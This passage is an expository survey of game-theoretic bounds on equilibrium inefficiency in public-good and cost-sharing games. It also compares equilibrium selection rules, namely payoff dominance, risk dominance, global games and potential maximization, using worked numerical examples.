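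For threshold projects, a direct argument bounds the welfare loss in equilibria that provide the good. Suppose $n$ players each value the project at $v$ and it needs $k$ contributors. Exactly $k$ players contribute in such an equilibrium, and none of them pays more than $v$, so welfare is at least $(n-k)v$. The optimum can't exceed $nv$, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is at most $n/(n-k)$. With 100 players and 10 contributors, cost misallocation can raise the ratio to no more than 1.11. The bound is nearly exact if some 10 players could contribute at almost no cost and the equilibrium has 10 others paying almost $v$. It is weak when most of the group has to contribute, as in the three-player project, where it is 3.

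Concern for others doesn't repair the coordination failure. If A, B and C each cared only about total welfare, all four equilibria would survive, because any change by one player lowers the total. Rahn and Schäfer study players who maximize a weighted average of their own payoff and welfare. The weights make no difference if each player's payoff equals what their presence adds to welfare, because the rest of welfare is what the others would have without that player, which the player can't affect. In other games, caring about others can weaken the guarantee. For congestion games with linear costs, the best bound on the cost ratio provable by smoothness rises from 5/2 to 17/3 when players may also care about their friends' costs.

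### Potential functions and the best equilibrium

To bound the price of stability, it is enough to find one good equilibrium. The usual tool is a potential function, a single function $\Phi$ of all players' actions that changes by exactly the payoff change of any player who deviates alone. The three-player project has the potential

$$\Phi = 10\cdot[\text{at least two contribute}]-(\text{total cost of the contributors}).$$

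When a player starts or stops contributing, $\Phi$ changes only by that player's own value and cost. It equals 4 if A and B contribute, 1 if A and C do, −1 if B and C do, and 0 if nobody does. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium because any one player's switch lowers $\Phi$. For example, the possible switches from B and C lower it to −3, −4 and −7.

A finite game with a potential always has a pure equilibrium, since nobody can gain by deviating alone from the outcome where $\Phi$ is highest. Robert Rosenthal used this argument for congestion games, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalized it. The argument does not establish whether players tend towards that outcome.

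The outcome with the highest potential is also a good one if potential and welfare are never far apart. Suppose $a\,W(s)\le\Phi(s)\le b\,W(s)$ for every outcome, with $a$ and $b$ positive. If $\hat s$ maximizes the potential, then

$$b\,W(\hat s)\ge\Phi(\hat s)\ge\Phi(s^*)\ge a\,W^*,$$

so the price of stability is at most $b/a$. The three-player project has no such constants, because welfare counts the project's value three times and the potential counts it once. With costs of 2, 12 and 15, contributions by A and B have a welfare of 16 but a potential of −4. The potential is then highest when nobody contributes.

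The method succeeds in the network games of Anshelevich and colleagues, where the users of a link split its cost equally. The worst equilibrium there can cost $n$ times the optimum, as in the earlier example with a cheap and an overpriced link. For the best equilibrium, take the potential that charges each link of cost $c$ with $x$ users

$$c\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1x\right).$$

A player who joins the link as its $x$-th user pays $c/x$, which is the term that joining adds to the potential. The potential is at least the total cost and at most $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ times the total cost. If players start at the optimum and switch one at a time whenever this saves them money, each switch lowers the potential, so they eventually stop at an equilibrium. The cost of this equilibrium is at most its potential, which is no higher than the potential at the optimum, which is at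 most $H_n$ times the optimal cost.

Anshelevich and colleagues also show that no smaller bound is possible. In a version of their example, four households need a water connection. They can share a pipe that costs 12.2, or build private pipes that cost 12, 6, 4 and 3 respectively. Sharing is optimal, and each household then pays 3.05. But the fourth can save 0.05 by building its own pipe. The other three would then pay 4.07 each, so the third also leaves, and the remaining two follow for the same reason. In the only equilibrium, all four households have private pipes, at a total cost of 25, so the cost ratio is 2.05. The potential falls with each departure, from 25.42 to 25.37, 25.30, 25.20 and finally 25.

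The bound $H_n$ grows slowly. It is 2.08 for four players and 5.19 for a hundred, while the ratio for the worst equilibrium can reach 4 and 100. An adviser can apply the result by proposing the optimum and letting the players adjust. However, the adjustment can take exponentially many steps in the number of players, and finding the cheapest equilibrium is NP-hard. The result also relies on equal shares. If players pay in proportion to how much traffic they send, the game may have no potential, and the price of stability can grow in proportion to the number of players.

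### Effort divided among joint projects

Potential and welfare match perfectly in the games of *Contribution Games in Networks* (Anshelevich and Hoefer, 2010). The players are the nodes of a network, and each link is a joint project of the two players it connects. Each player has a fixed budget of effort to divide among their projects. Both partners receive the project's full reward, which depends on how much each put in. Players lose nothing by putting in effort except the chance to use it on other projects.

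When a player moves effort between projects, their partners' total payoff changes by the same amount as their own. Half of welfare is therefore an exact potential. The welfare optimum maximizes this potential, so it is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1.

The worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad compared with the optimum. Suppose four players stand in a row, each with one day of effort, and each pair of neighbours shares a project. The two outer projects give each partner the smaller of the partners' efforts, and the middle project gives each partner $M$ times the smaller effort. If players 1 and 2 work on one outer project and players 3 and 4 on the other, everybody gets 1 and welfare is 4. Player 2 gains nothing by moving to the middle project alone, because player 3's effort there would still be 0. With $M=100$, players 2 and 3 could get 100 each from the middle project,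 for a total welfare of 200. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is then 50, and it grows without limit as $M$ increases. It is also an equilibrium for all four players to be idle, since nobody gains by starting alone, and welfare is then 0.

A pair could easily escape from such an equilibrium, so Anshelevich and Hoefer turn to pairwise equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone and no two neighbours can both gain by changing together. In the row of four, players 2 and 3 always choose the middle project if $M > 1$, because no other project gives either of them as much.

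| $M$ | Welfare with the outer projects | Welfare with the middle project | Higher ÷ lower | Optimum ÷ pairwise equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 200 | 50 | 1 |

When $M$ is large, the pair's ability to deviate jointly benefits the group. When $M$ is slightly above 1, it does harm, because players 2 and 3 can gain 0.1 each by abandoning the optimum and leaving players 1 and 4 with nothing. The optimum is then no longer stable. Joint deviations thus lower the price of anarchy from infinity to at most 2, but they can raise the price of stability from 1 to almost 2.

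The proof that the ratio never exceeds 2 is simplest when rewards rise at least in proportion to each partner's effort. There is then an optimum in which nobody splits their budget. If both partners spend their whole budgets on a project at that optimum, at least one of them must already earn as much in any pairwise equilibrium as they would from that project, or both would gain by moving there. That player is the project's witness. If only one partner spends anything on the project, that partner is the witness, because otherwise they would gain by moving there alone. Nobody is the witness for two projects, because each player spends their whole budget on one. The witnesses' payoffs therefore add up to at least the sum of all project rewards at the optimum, which is half of optimal welfare. Anshelevich and Hoefer prove the same bound in other ways for rewards with diminishing returns and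 for several games where only the smaller effort counts.

These bounds apply only if a pairwise equilibrium exists. Suppose three players, each with one unit of effort, are all linked to one another, and each project gives both partners the square root of the product of their efforts. The only candidate for a pairwise equilibrium is for all three to split their effort evenly, which gives each a payoff of 1. But two of them could each put three quarters of their effort into their joint project and get 1.10, so this game has no pairwise equilibrium. Deciding whether a given game has one is NP-hard in general. The optimum is approximately a pairwise equilibrium, in that no pair can deviate from it and more than double both partners' payoffs. If a pair could, the total value of those two players' projects would rise, and the outcome would not have been optimal.

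With projects of up to $k$ players, the ratio becomes about $k$ if all the members of a project can deviate together. The counting argument is the same, except that welfare now includes a project's reward up to $k$ times, while the project still has only one witness. If projects differ in size, even the best Nash equilibrium can be inefficient. Suppose only one player has any effort to contribute, and chooses between a project that gives 1.1 to each of its two members and one that gives 1 to each of its three members. That player picks the first, so welfare is 2.2 instead of 3.

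### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium extends the test to groups of any size. An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group of players can change their actions together so that every member is strictly better off. In the three-player project, the only equilibrium that fails this test is the one without contributors. Strong equilibrium therefore rules out coordination failure but not cost misallocation, and the price of anarchy falls from infinity to $24/19$, the ratio found earlier for the equilibria that provide the project. Those three equilibria pass because any group that wanted to relieve a current contributor would have to include the player who isn't contributing, and that player already gets 10, the highest possible payoff.

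*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) adapts smoothness to strong equilibria. If all players moved together from a strong equilibrium $s$ to the optimum, at least one of them would not gain. That player goes first in a list. If only the remaining players moved, at least one of them would not gain either, and that player goes second. Repeating this step puts every player in the list. Each player's equilibrium payoff is then at least what they would get if they and everyone after them in the list moved. The game is coalitionally smooth if, for every order of the players, these hypothetical payoffs add up to at least $\lambda W^*-\mu W(s)$. In such a game, $W^*/W(s)$ is again at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$.

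This version gives a bound for the three-player project, where ordinary smoothness gave none. Suppose nobody contributes and the order is A, B, C. When all three move to the optimum, A gets 8. When only B and C move, B gets −4. When only C moves, nothing changes and C gets 0. The sum is 4, and no starting point or order gives less. The inequality therefore holds with $\lambda=1/6$ and $\mu=0$, which bounds the ratio by 6. The players can also move to an outcome other than the optimum. If they move to the one where all three contribute, the sum is at least 7 and the bound improves to $24/7$, about 3.4, which is still well above the true ratio of 1.26.

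Bachrach and colleagues prove a bound of 2 on the price of anarchy for equilibria that withstand joint deviations, in every game where contributions never lower welfare and each player gets at least what they add to it. Unlike the result for valid utility games, this doesn't require diminishing returns. As players leave the moving group one at a time, welfare goes from $W^*$ down to $W(s)$, and each player's payoff is at least the drop when they leave, so the payoffs add up to at least $W^*-W(s)$. If equilibria only have to withstand deviations by single players, the price of anarchy in this class can be as high as the number of players.

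For fair cost sharing, Bachrach and colleagues cite a result by Amir Epstein and co-authors that even the worst strong equilibrium costs at most $H_n$ times the optimum. The outcome with all $n$ players on the overpriced link is not a strong equilibrium, because they would all move to the cheap one together. The four private pipes are a strong equilibrium, at about twice the optimal cost. If all four households returned to the shared pipe, the fourth would pay 3.05 instead of 3, and no smaller group could make all its members better off.

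### Is joint deviation plausible?

In the three-player project, an agreement between A and B needs no enforcement, because neither wants to withdraw once each expects the other to contribute. They only need to be able to talk and to trust each other.

Other agreements would need a binding contract. In the linear game with four players, nobody contributes in the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong equilibrium, because each player would gain 10 if all four contributed together, so the game has no strong equilibrium. But a player who then broke the agreement would gain another 5, so the players couldn't sustain it. The definition of strong equilibrium rules out the status quo anyway. A bound on the worst strong equilibrium is therefore vacuous for such a game, and Bachrach and colleagues point out that small and simple cost-sharing games may also have no strong equilibrium.

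Even a self-enforcing agreement can be hard to reach when the players disagree about who should take part, as A, B and C do. The definition of strong equilibrium implies that some pair could profitably start, but it doesn't determine which pair will or how long they will wait for one another. Group size also matters, because agreement between pairs prevents coordination failure in a project that needs two contributors but not in one that needs fifty. In the larger project, the price of anarchy remains infinite if only pairs can deviate.

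Side payments make more joint deviations possible. If a group moves whenever doing so raises its total payoff, only the efficient equilibrium of the three-player project is stable, because C could pay a player with a lower cost to take over. In the pipe example, the first household saves 8.95 by sharing and could compensate the fourth for its loss of 0.05. Any outcome that is stable against such moves must be optimal, because otherwise all players would move together to a better one, but many games have no stable outcome.

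Bachrach and colleagues therefore also study play that never settles, in which groups keep forming and choosing whatever maximizes their members' total payoff. The guarantee on long-run welfare is weaker than the strong-equilibrium guarantee by a factor of at most $H_n$. For ten players, a guaranteed ratio of 2 becomes 5.9.

### Rules for sharing the reward

The rules for who benefits are fixed in all these games, but in practice an organizer can often choose them. Polevoy, Trajanovski and de Weerdt (2014), in *Nash Equilibria in Shared Effort Games*, study players who divide a budget of time among projects whose value is proportional to the total time spent on them. Each project's value is split equally among everyone who contributes at least a fraction $\theta$ of the largest individual contribution to it. This threshold determines who shares the value, whereas the threshold in a threshold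 project determines whether there is any value.

Without such a threshold, every eligible player gets a share, and the sum of each project's value per eligible player is a potential, so a pure equilibrium exists. With a threshold, one may not exist. For two players with budgets $\theta B_2\le B_1\le B_2$, where $0<\theta<1$, Polevoy and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the second-best kind of project is worth at most half as much per hour as the best kind and $B_1\ge k\theta B_2$, where $k$ is the number of projects of the best kind.

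Polevoy and colleagues illustrate the model with two scientists who have 5 and 20 hours. An hour is worth 4 on one paper and 2 on another, and $\theta$ is 0.2. If both spend all their time on the first paper, its value is 100 and each gets 50. The first scientist needs at least 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours to count as an author. A scientist who moved an hour to the second paper would lose half of 4 and gain 2, so neither benefits from moving. If the second paper were worth 3 an hour, moving time there would be worthwhile and no pure equilibrium would exist. If there were two equally good best papers, the scientist with 20 hours could crowd the other out of one of them. The condition also fails in that case, because it requires the first scientist to have at least 8 hours.

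A stricter rule for authorship can also reduce welfare. At $\theta=0.3$, the first scientist has 5 hours but would need 6 to be an author of the best paper alongside a colleague who spends 20 on it. In one equilibrium, the first scientist spends all 5 hours on the second paper. The colleague spends 18.5 hours on the best paper and 1.5 on the second, which is just enough to get half the credit for it. Welfare is $74+13=87$, compared with 100 at the optimum.

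Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, look for a payment rule that works when the organizer doesn't know the players' costs. A platform with a budget $B$ wants people to contribute content. Its value $v(S)$ from a set $S$ of contributors has diminishing returns, and each person decides whether to take part at a private cost $c_i$. The platform pays each contributor in proportion to what they add:

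$$p_i=B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

Diminishing returns ensure that these payments never exceed the budget. Moreover, a pure equilibrium always exists. Joining a set $S$ pays if the new value $v(S\cup\{i\})$, multiplied by $1-c_i/B$, exceeds the old value $v(S)$. Every profitable move therefore raises

$$v(S)\prod_{i\in S}\left(1-\frac{c_i}{B}\right).$$

This is a weaker kind of potential, since it rises whenever a player gains but not by the same amount. The same condition also bounds the price of anarchy. Let $h$ be the highest individual cost as a share of the budget $B$. Anyone outside $S$ would add at most $v(S)\cdot\frac{c_i/B}{1-h}$. The members of the best affordable set cost at most $B$ in total, so those missing from $S$ would together add at most $v(S)/(1-h)$. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $1+\frac{1}{1-h}$, which approaches 2 when each cost is small relative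 to the budget.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee a bound below 2. They also show that the Shapley value can leave the game without a pure equilibrium. This seemingly fairer rule rewards people according to their average contribution over all orders in which they might have joined.

Suppose the budget is 100, one star creator adds 100 at no cost, and ten others each add 11 at a cost of 10. If only the star is on the platform, a newcomer would receive $100\cdot 11/111$, or about 9.9, which is less than its cost, so it stays out. The platform's value is then 100, although its budget could cover the costs of all eleven contributors, for a value of 210. The ratio of 2.1 is close to the bound of 2.11 for $h=0.1$. Welfare, which also counts contributors' costs, is 100 in equilibrium and 110 at the optimum, a ratio of only 1.1.

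The guarantee again depends on diminishing returns. If the platform paid A, B and C by this rule for a project that needs two contributors, a player who contributed alone would add nothing and receive nothing, so having no contributors would remain an equilibrium however large the budget.

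## Payoff dominance, risk dominance and the potential function as selection rules

Bounds for strong equilibria assume that players can agree to move together. Players who can't must each guess which equilibrium the others expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this problem by reasoning alone in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, they wanted a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game using only the game's mathematical structure. Their two main criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance. A third rule, which other theorists proposed for games with a potential function, selects the equilibrium where the potential is highest.

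### Payoff dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In the three-player project, payoff dominance rules out the equilibrium without contributors but doesn't select among the three pairs, since the players rank them differently. In the dyke game, where the farmers all rank the equilibria the same way, it selects the full height of 5 metres.

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) object that the usual argument for payoff dominance almost assumes the collective rationality it is meant to explain. That argument holds that players who could talk would persuade each other to play the better equilibrium, and that because they all know this, they don't need to talk. van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both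 players are better off if both accept, but accepting pays only if you are more than 90% sure the other person will accept. They believe many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

Robert Aumann argued that talking beforehand may not help players coordinate. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Even a hunter who intends to catch hares wants the other to hunt the stag, so a promise to hunt the stag is no evidence that the hunter will do so. The objection is weaker for a project that needs every player, because someone who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do and gains nothing by misleading them.

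Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, but they conceded in a postscript that communication can't be relied on to bring about the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Players must instead treat payoff dominance as part of rationality from the start. Van Damme adds that subgroups can undermine an equilibrium that is better for everybody. In his example, player 3 can end the game with 1 for each player or let players 1 and 2 continue. Those two can then coordinate on an outcome that gives all three players 2, or on one that gives them 3 each and player 3 nothing. The equilibrium that gives everyone 2 payoff-dominates stopping, but player 3 has good reason to stop because players 1 and 2 both prefer the outcome that gives them 3.

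### Risk dominance in a project for two

Suppose a project succeeds only if two players both contribute. Player $i$ values it at $v_i$ and can contribute at a cost $c_i$, where $0<c_i<v_i$, and contributions are not refunded. Both contributing is an equilibrium, and so is neither contributing. If player 1 expects player 2 to contribute with probability $p$, contributing gives player 1 an expected payoff of $pv_1-c_1$. Player 1 therefore gains from contributing only if $p>c_1/v_1$. Likewise, player 2 gains only if it expects player 1 to contribute with probability above $c_2/v_2$.

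Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that demands less confidence overall. Staying out requires player 1 to believe that player 2 will stay out with a probability of at least $1-c_1/v_1$, and similarly for player 2. Provision is therefore risk dominant if

$$\frac{c_1}{v_1}+\frac{c_2}{v_2}<\left(1-\frac{c_1}{v_1}\right)+\left(1-\frac{c_2}{v_2}\right),$$

which simplifies to

$$\frac{c_1}{v_1}+\frac{c_2}{v_2}<1.$$

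Harsanyi and Selten originally compared equilibria by the product of the losses that players would suffer by deviating alone. Player $i$ would lose $v_i-c_i$ by deviating from provision and $c_i$ by deviating from failure. Provision therefore has the larger product if $(v_1-c_1)(v_2-c_2)>c_1c_2$. Multiplying out and dividing by $v_1v_2$ gives the same condition, $c_1/v_1+c_2/v_2<1$.

Suppose the players value the project at 4 and 20, and their costs are 3 and 6. Provision gives the pair a net gain of $24-9=15$, but their cost-to-value ratios, 0.75 and 0.30, add up to 1.05, so failure is risk dominant. Equivalently, the product of the deviation losses is 14 for provision and 18 for failure. This happens because player 1 gains only 1 from the project and risks 3. If the same total cost were split into 2 and 7, the ratios would add up to 0.85, and provision would be risk dominant.

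Harsanyi and Selten also derived the criterion for two-player games with two actions from four axioms. First, any two strict equilibria can be compared, with ties allowed. Second, two equilibria tie in a symmetric game if each player prefers a different one. Third, only best replies matter. Fourth, raising a player's payoff in an equilibrium never lowers that equilibrium's ranking. Under the third axiom, the comparison depends only on the two required levels of confidence. The second axiom implies a tie when they sum to 1, and the fourth determines the result in all other cases.

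The third axiom is also the most contestable. Suppose that, with costs of 2 and 7, an outsider pays each player 15 whenever the other player stays out. Nobody's best reply changes, because no player can affect their own bonus, so risk dominance still selects provision. But both players now prefer failure, which gives them 15 each, to provision, which gives them 2 and 13. Payoff dominance therefore switches to failure.

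Risk dominance can also decide who contributes. To compare two equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten first set aside any player who does the same thing in both. In the three-player project, A contributes in both the equilibrium with B and the one with C, so the choice is whether B or C joins A. If B contributes, the deviation losses are 6 for B and 7 for C, whose product is 42. If C contributes, they are 4 and 3, whose product is 12. The equilibrium in which A and B contribute therefore risk-dominates the one in which A and C do, and by a similar calculation it also risk-dominates the one in which B and C do.

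The lower-cost player is favored in this comparison only because B and C value the project equally. If only one volunteer were needed between the player with a value of 4 and a cost of 3 and the player with a value of 20 and a cost of 6, the risk-dominant volunteer would be the second, whose ratio of cost to value is lower, even though the first could do the job for 3 instead of 6. When the players are identical, Harsanyi and Selten's theory requires a symmetric solution, which rules out every pure equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma and leaves the less efficient mixed one.

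### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme strengthened the case for risk dominance by showing that it follows from small doubts about the payoffs. Suppose a project needs two players to contribute and is worth 10 to each. Contributing costs both the same amount $c$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 14, where a negative cost means that they enjoy the work. Each player sees only their own estimate of $c$, with a small independent error. A player never contributes if their estimate is above 10 and always does if it is below 0.

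These extreme cases determine what players do in between. Suppose nobody contributes at cost estimates above some level $k$, which starts at 10. A player whose estimate is exactly $k$ thinks the other player's is higher with probability 1/2. The other player therefore contributes with probability at most 1/2, and the expected benefit of contributing is at most 5. If $k$ is above 5, the player does not contribute, and neither does a player with a slightly lower estimate, so $k$ can be lowered until it reaches 5. The same argument from below shows that everybody contributes at estimates under 5. Each player thus contributes when the cost is less than half the value, as risk dominance prescribes.

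van Damme and Carlsson (1993) prove in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that this holds for two-player games with two actions in general. As the errors vanish, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice. The name "global game" refers to the range of possible games from which chance draws the actual one.

The argument also explains the condition for players who differ. Suppose each player contributes when their estimate is below a switching point, and the two points are close together. Let $P_1$ be the probability that player 1, with an estimate at their own switching point, assigns to player 2 contributing, and define $P_2$ in the same way. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) shows that such probabilities add up to 1 for any number of players. With two players,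 this is because $P_1$ is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls on one side of a certain number, and $P_2$ is the probability that it falls on the other side. Both players are willing to contribute only if $c_1/v_1\le P_1$ and $c_2/v_2\le P_2$, which is impossible if the two ratios add up to 1.05.

The result depends on what the players are uncertain about. If they know the cost but not the value, and the project needs both of them, a player who expects the other to stay out does better by not contributing, however high the value is. Elimination then shows that nobody contributes if the value is less than twice the cost, but it can't show that anybody contributes when the value is higher.

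It also matters that the uncertainty is about something the players have in common. Suppose instead that the project needs all $n$ players, and each is independently prevented from contributing with a small probability $e$. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone who can contribute does so if $(1-e)^{n-1}v\ge c$. With $v=10$, $c=4$ and $e=0.05$, this holds for 10 players but not for 20. For any given number of players, it holds once $e$ is small enough, so both the good and the bad equilibrium survive. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of uncertainty depends on the situation.

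They also admit that their players reason much further ahead than the hunters in Rousseau's story, who abandon the stag as soon as a hare runs past. Players who learn from experience may not reach the safer equilibrium either. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023) models two learning populations in a stag hunt. A wide spread of initial beliefs led to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while a narrow spread around the same average led to the safer one.

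### More than two players

Theorists agree on how to define risk dominance for two players with two actions, but not on how to extend it to larger games. Suppose a project needs contributions from all $n$ identical players, each of whom values it at $v$ and can contribute at a cost $c$. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several rules for games of this kind. The rules differ in their assumptions about what each player believes about the others.

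Harsanyi and Selten assume that each player expects either all the others to contribute or none of them to, and contributes if the probability that all do is above $c/v$. An observer who considers all values of that probability equally likely expects each player to contribute with probability $1-c/v$, independently of the rest. Provision is then risk dominant if $(1-c/v)^{n-1}>c/v$. Werner Güth and B. Kalkofen instead ask whether a player would contribute if each of the others tossed a coin, which gives the condition $(1/2)^{n-1}>c/v$. Another rule by Güth compares the products of the deviation losses, and its result does not depend on the number of players.

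When payoffs are slightly uncertain, a player at the common switching point is equally likely to have any rank among the players' estimates. The chance that all the others have lower estimates, and therefore contribute, is $1/n$, so the project goes ahead if $v/n>c$. The potential is $v-nc$ when all contribute and 0 when none do, so it favours provision under the same condition. The table shows the cost below which each rule selects provision when $v=10$.

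| Rule | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product of deviation losses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 5 | 3.82 | 1.76 |
| Uncertain payoffs, or highest potential | 5 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Others toss coins | 5 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Apart from payoff dominance, the rules agree for two players but soon diverge as players are added. At a cost of 1.5, ten players provide the project under Harsanyi and Selten's rule but not under the uncertain-payoff rule. The uncertain-payoff rule has a better foundation than the others because it comes from a fully specified game, whereas they rely on an assumed process of reasoning. However, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the uniqueness result to many players and actions and find that the selected equilibrium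 may depend on how the errors are distributed. According to Basteck and colleagues, this can't happen with identical players who have two actions each, but it can with three players who differ.

Adding an action can also change which equilibrium is selected, even if nobody ends up using it. Basteck and colleagues consider three lenders who can each keep 1 or lend it to a firm. A lender gets back 0 if nobody else lends, 2/3 if one other does and 2 if both do. If these three cases are equally likely, lending brings 0.89 on average, so the selected equilibrium is for nobody to lend. The selection changes if the firm also offers secured loans, which repay 2/3, 4/3 or 3/2 depending on what the others do. Between a secured loan and no loan, the secured loan is selected because it brings 1.11 on average. Between the two kinds of loan, the unsecured one is selected, with an average of 1.56 against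 1.44. All three lenders therefore make unsecured loans, and each gets 2 instead of 1. The secured option makes lending less risky because the others are now likely to lend in some form.

### Why the argument fails when surplus contributors are useless

The results for many players require strategic complementarity, which means that a player's incentive to contribute never falls when others contribute more. A project that needs every player satisfies this condition, as does the lending example, but a project that needs only some of the players does not. For example, if two of three players are enough, the project is worth 10 to each player and contributing costs $c$, then contributing changes a player's payoff by $-c$ if nobody else contributes, $10-c$ if one other player does, and $-c$ if both do.

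Suppose three identical players estimate the cost with small errors, and each contributes when their estimate is below some cutoff. A player whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two of the others have lower estimates. Contributing is useful only if exactly one of them does, so the cutoff would have to be $10/3$. But a player with an estimate of 2 is almost certain that both of the others will contribute, and therefore does better to stay out. So these strategies are not an equilibrium. Elimination fails for the same reason, because knowing that others contribute at low costs no longer gives a player a reason to do the same.

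Van Damme and Carlsson point out that a public good can fit their model if non-contributors can be excluded from it. With exclusion, a contributor gains $10-c$ if at least one other player contributes, and a non-contributor gets 0. The incentive to contribute no longer falls as more of the others contribute, and a player at the switching point contributes if $\frac{2}{3}\cdot 10>c$. All three players therefore contribute at any cost below 6.67, although two would be enough. Without exclusion, slight uncertainty about payoffs gives no general reason to expect one pair to contribute rather than another, or any pair rather than nobody.

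### Choosing the highest potential

Suppose every player values the good at $G(s)$ when the contributions are $s$, and write $C(s)$ for the sum of all contributors' costs. The potential is

$$\Phi(s)=G(s)-C(s),$$

as it was in the three-player project. Myatt and Wallace offer an interpretation. The outcome with the highest potential is the one that a single player would choose if that player had to pay everybody's costs and received only their own benefit from the good.

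This rule has some formal appeal because all potential functions of a game differ only by a constant, so they are maximized at the same strategy profiles. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley noted that this gives a way to select among equilibria, but it doesn't explain why players would follow the rule. Ui, in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, looks for a justification in robustness, the requirement that an equilibrium survive when players have slight doubts about one another's payoffs. Myatt and Wallace base theirs on players who revise their choices one at a time and sometimes make mistakes.

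If the players value the good differently, the sum above is not a potential. In the two-player project, however, dividing each player's payoff by $v_i$ leaves their choices unchanged and gives a game whose potential is $1-c_1/v_1-c_2/v_2$ if both contribute and 0 if neither does. Provision has the higher potential if the two ratios add up to less than 1, so maximizing the potential selects the same equilibrium as risk dominance.

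The potential counts the benefit of the good once, while welfare counts it for each of the $n$ players:

$$W(s)=nG(s)-C(s)=\Phi(s)+(n-1)G(s).$$

This equation limits how much a group can lose under the rule. Let $\hat s$ be the outcome with the highest potential and $s^*$ the optimum. The loss is

$$W(s^*)-W(\hat s)=\big[\Phi(s^*)-\Phi(\hat s)\big]+(n-1)\big[G(s^*)-G(\hat s)\big].$$

The first bracket can't be positive, because no outcome has a higher potential than $\hat s$. Therefore

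$$W(s^*)-W(\hat s)\le(n-1)\big[G(s^*)-G(\hat s)\big].$$

The group loses at most $n-1$ times the shortfall in the good's value to one player. If there is no shortfall, there is no loss, so the rule never selects an equilibrium in which the wrong people provide the optimal amount. Since the loss can't be negative, the rule also never selects more of the good than is optimal, so it can err only by selecting too little.

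In the three-player project, the potential is highest when A and B contribute. The good is provided, so the bound is 0 and the outcome is optimal. Now suppose A's cost is 7 instead of 2. The cheapest pairs, A and B or B and C, cost 11 and have a potential of −1. The equilibrium without contributors has a potential of 0, so the rule selects it. The group loses the welfare of $30-11=19$ that either pair would have produced, and the bound is $2\cdot10=20$. Both pairs are still equilibria, and payoff dominance would rule out the outcome without contributors.

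In larger groups, the rule can reject projects that cost very little relative to their benefits. Suppose 100 people each value a project at 10, and the project needs ten contributors who each pay 1.01. The total cost is 10.10, slightly more than the project is worth to one person, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The group loses 989.90, just under the bound of 990, although each contributor would have paid only about a tenth of their own benefit. Because selected welfare is zero, the ratio of optimal to selected welfare is infinite, and no finite bound on that ratio holds for threshold projects in general.

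The ratio is finite in some other games. Anshelevich and colleagues' bound of $H_n$ for shared network links also holds for the equilibrium that the rule selects, which has the lowest potential because the players minimize costs. Their argument uses only the fact that this equilibrium's potential is no higher than the optimum's. In Anshelevich and Hoefer's games of joint projects, half of welfare is a potential, so the ratio is 1.

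Myatt and Wallace use the rule to choose a minimum contribution for a group. In one of their examples, four players can each contribute at most 2.5 at a cost of 0.5 per unit, and a total of $X$ is worth $\sqrt X$ to each of them. Without a minimum, they contribute 1 in total, for a welfare of 3.5. The optimum is 10, with a welfare of 7.65. If an organizer discards any total below 10, it is an equilibrium for everybody to contribute 2.5, but its potential is $3.16-5=-1.84$. The potential is 0 when nobody contributes, so the rule selects that equilibrium and the target reduces welfare to 0. The potential of meeting a target $X$ is $\sqrt X-X/2$, which is positive for targets below 4, so a target just under 4 gives a welfare of almost 6. Myatt and Wallace call higher targets self-defeating.

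### The minimum-effort game

The rule's predictions are most distinctive in the minimum-effort game, a general version of the dyke example. Each of $n$ players chooses an effort $e_i$, and everyone receives $b$ per unit of the lowest effort chosen. Effort costs player $i$ $c_i < b$ per unit. As with the dyke, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Neither small changes in the costs nor a larger group alters this set of equilibria.

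The potential is

$$\Phi=b\min(e_1,\dots,e_n)-\sum_i c_ie_i,$$

which equals $e\,(b-\sum_i c_i)$ when everybody chooses the same effort $e$. The highest effort therefore has the highest potential if the marginal benefit to one player exceeds the sum of all players' marginal costs. If it is less than the sum, the lowest effort does. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, derive this condition for identical players with $b=1$, where the critical value is $nc=1$. With two players it is the same as risk dominance, because a player who deviates alone by one unit loses $c$ at the lower effort and $1-c$ at the higher one.

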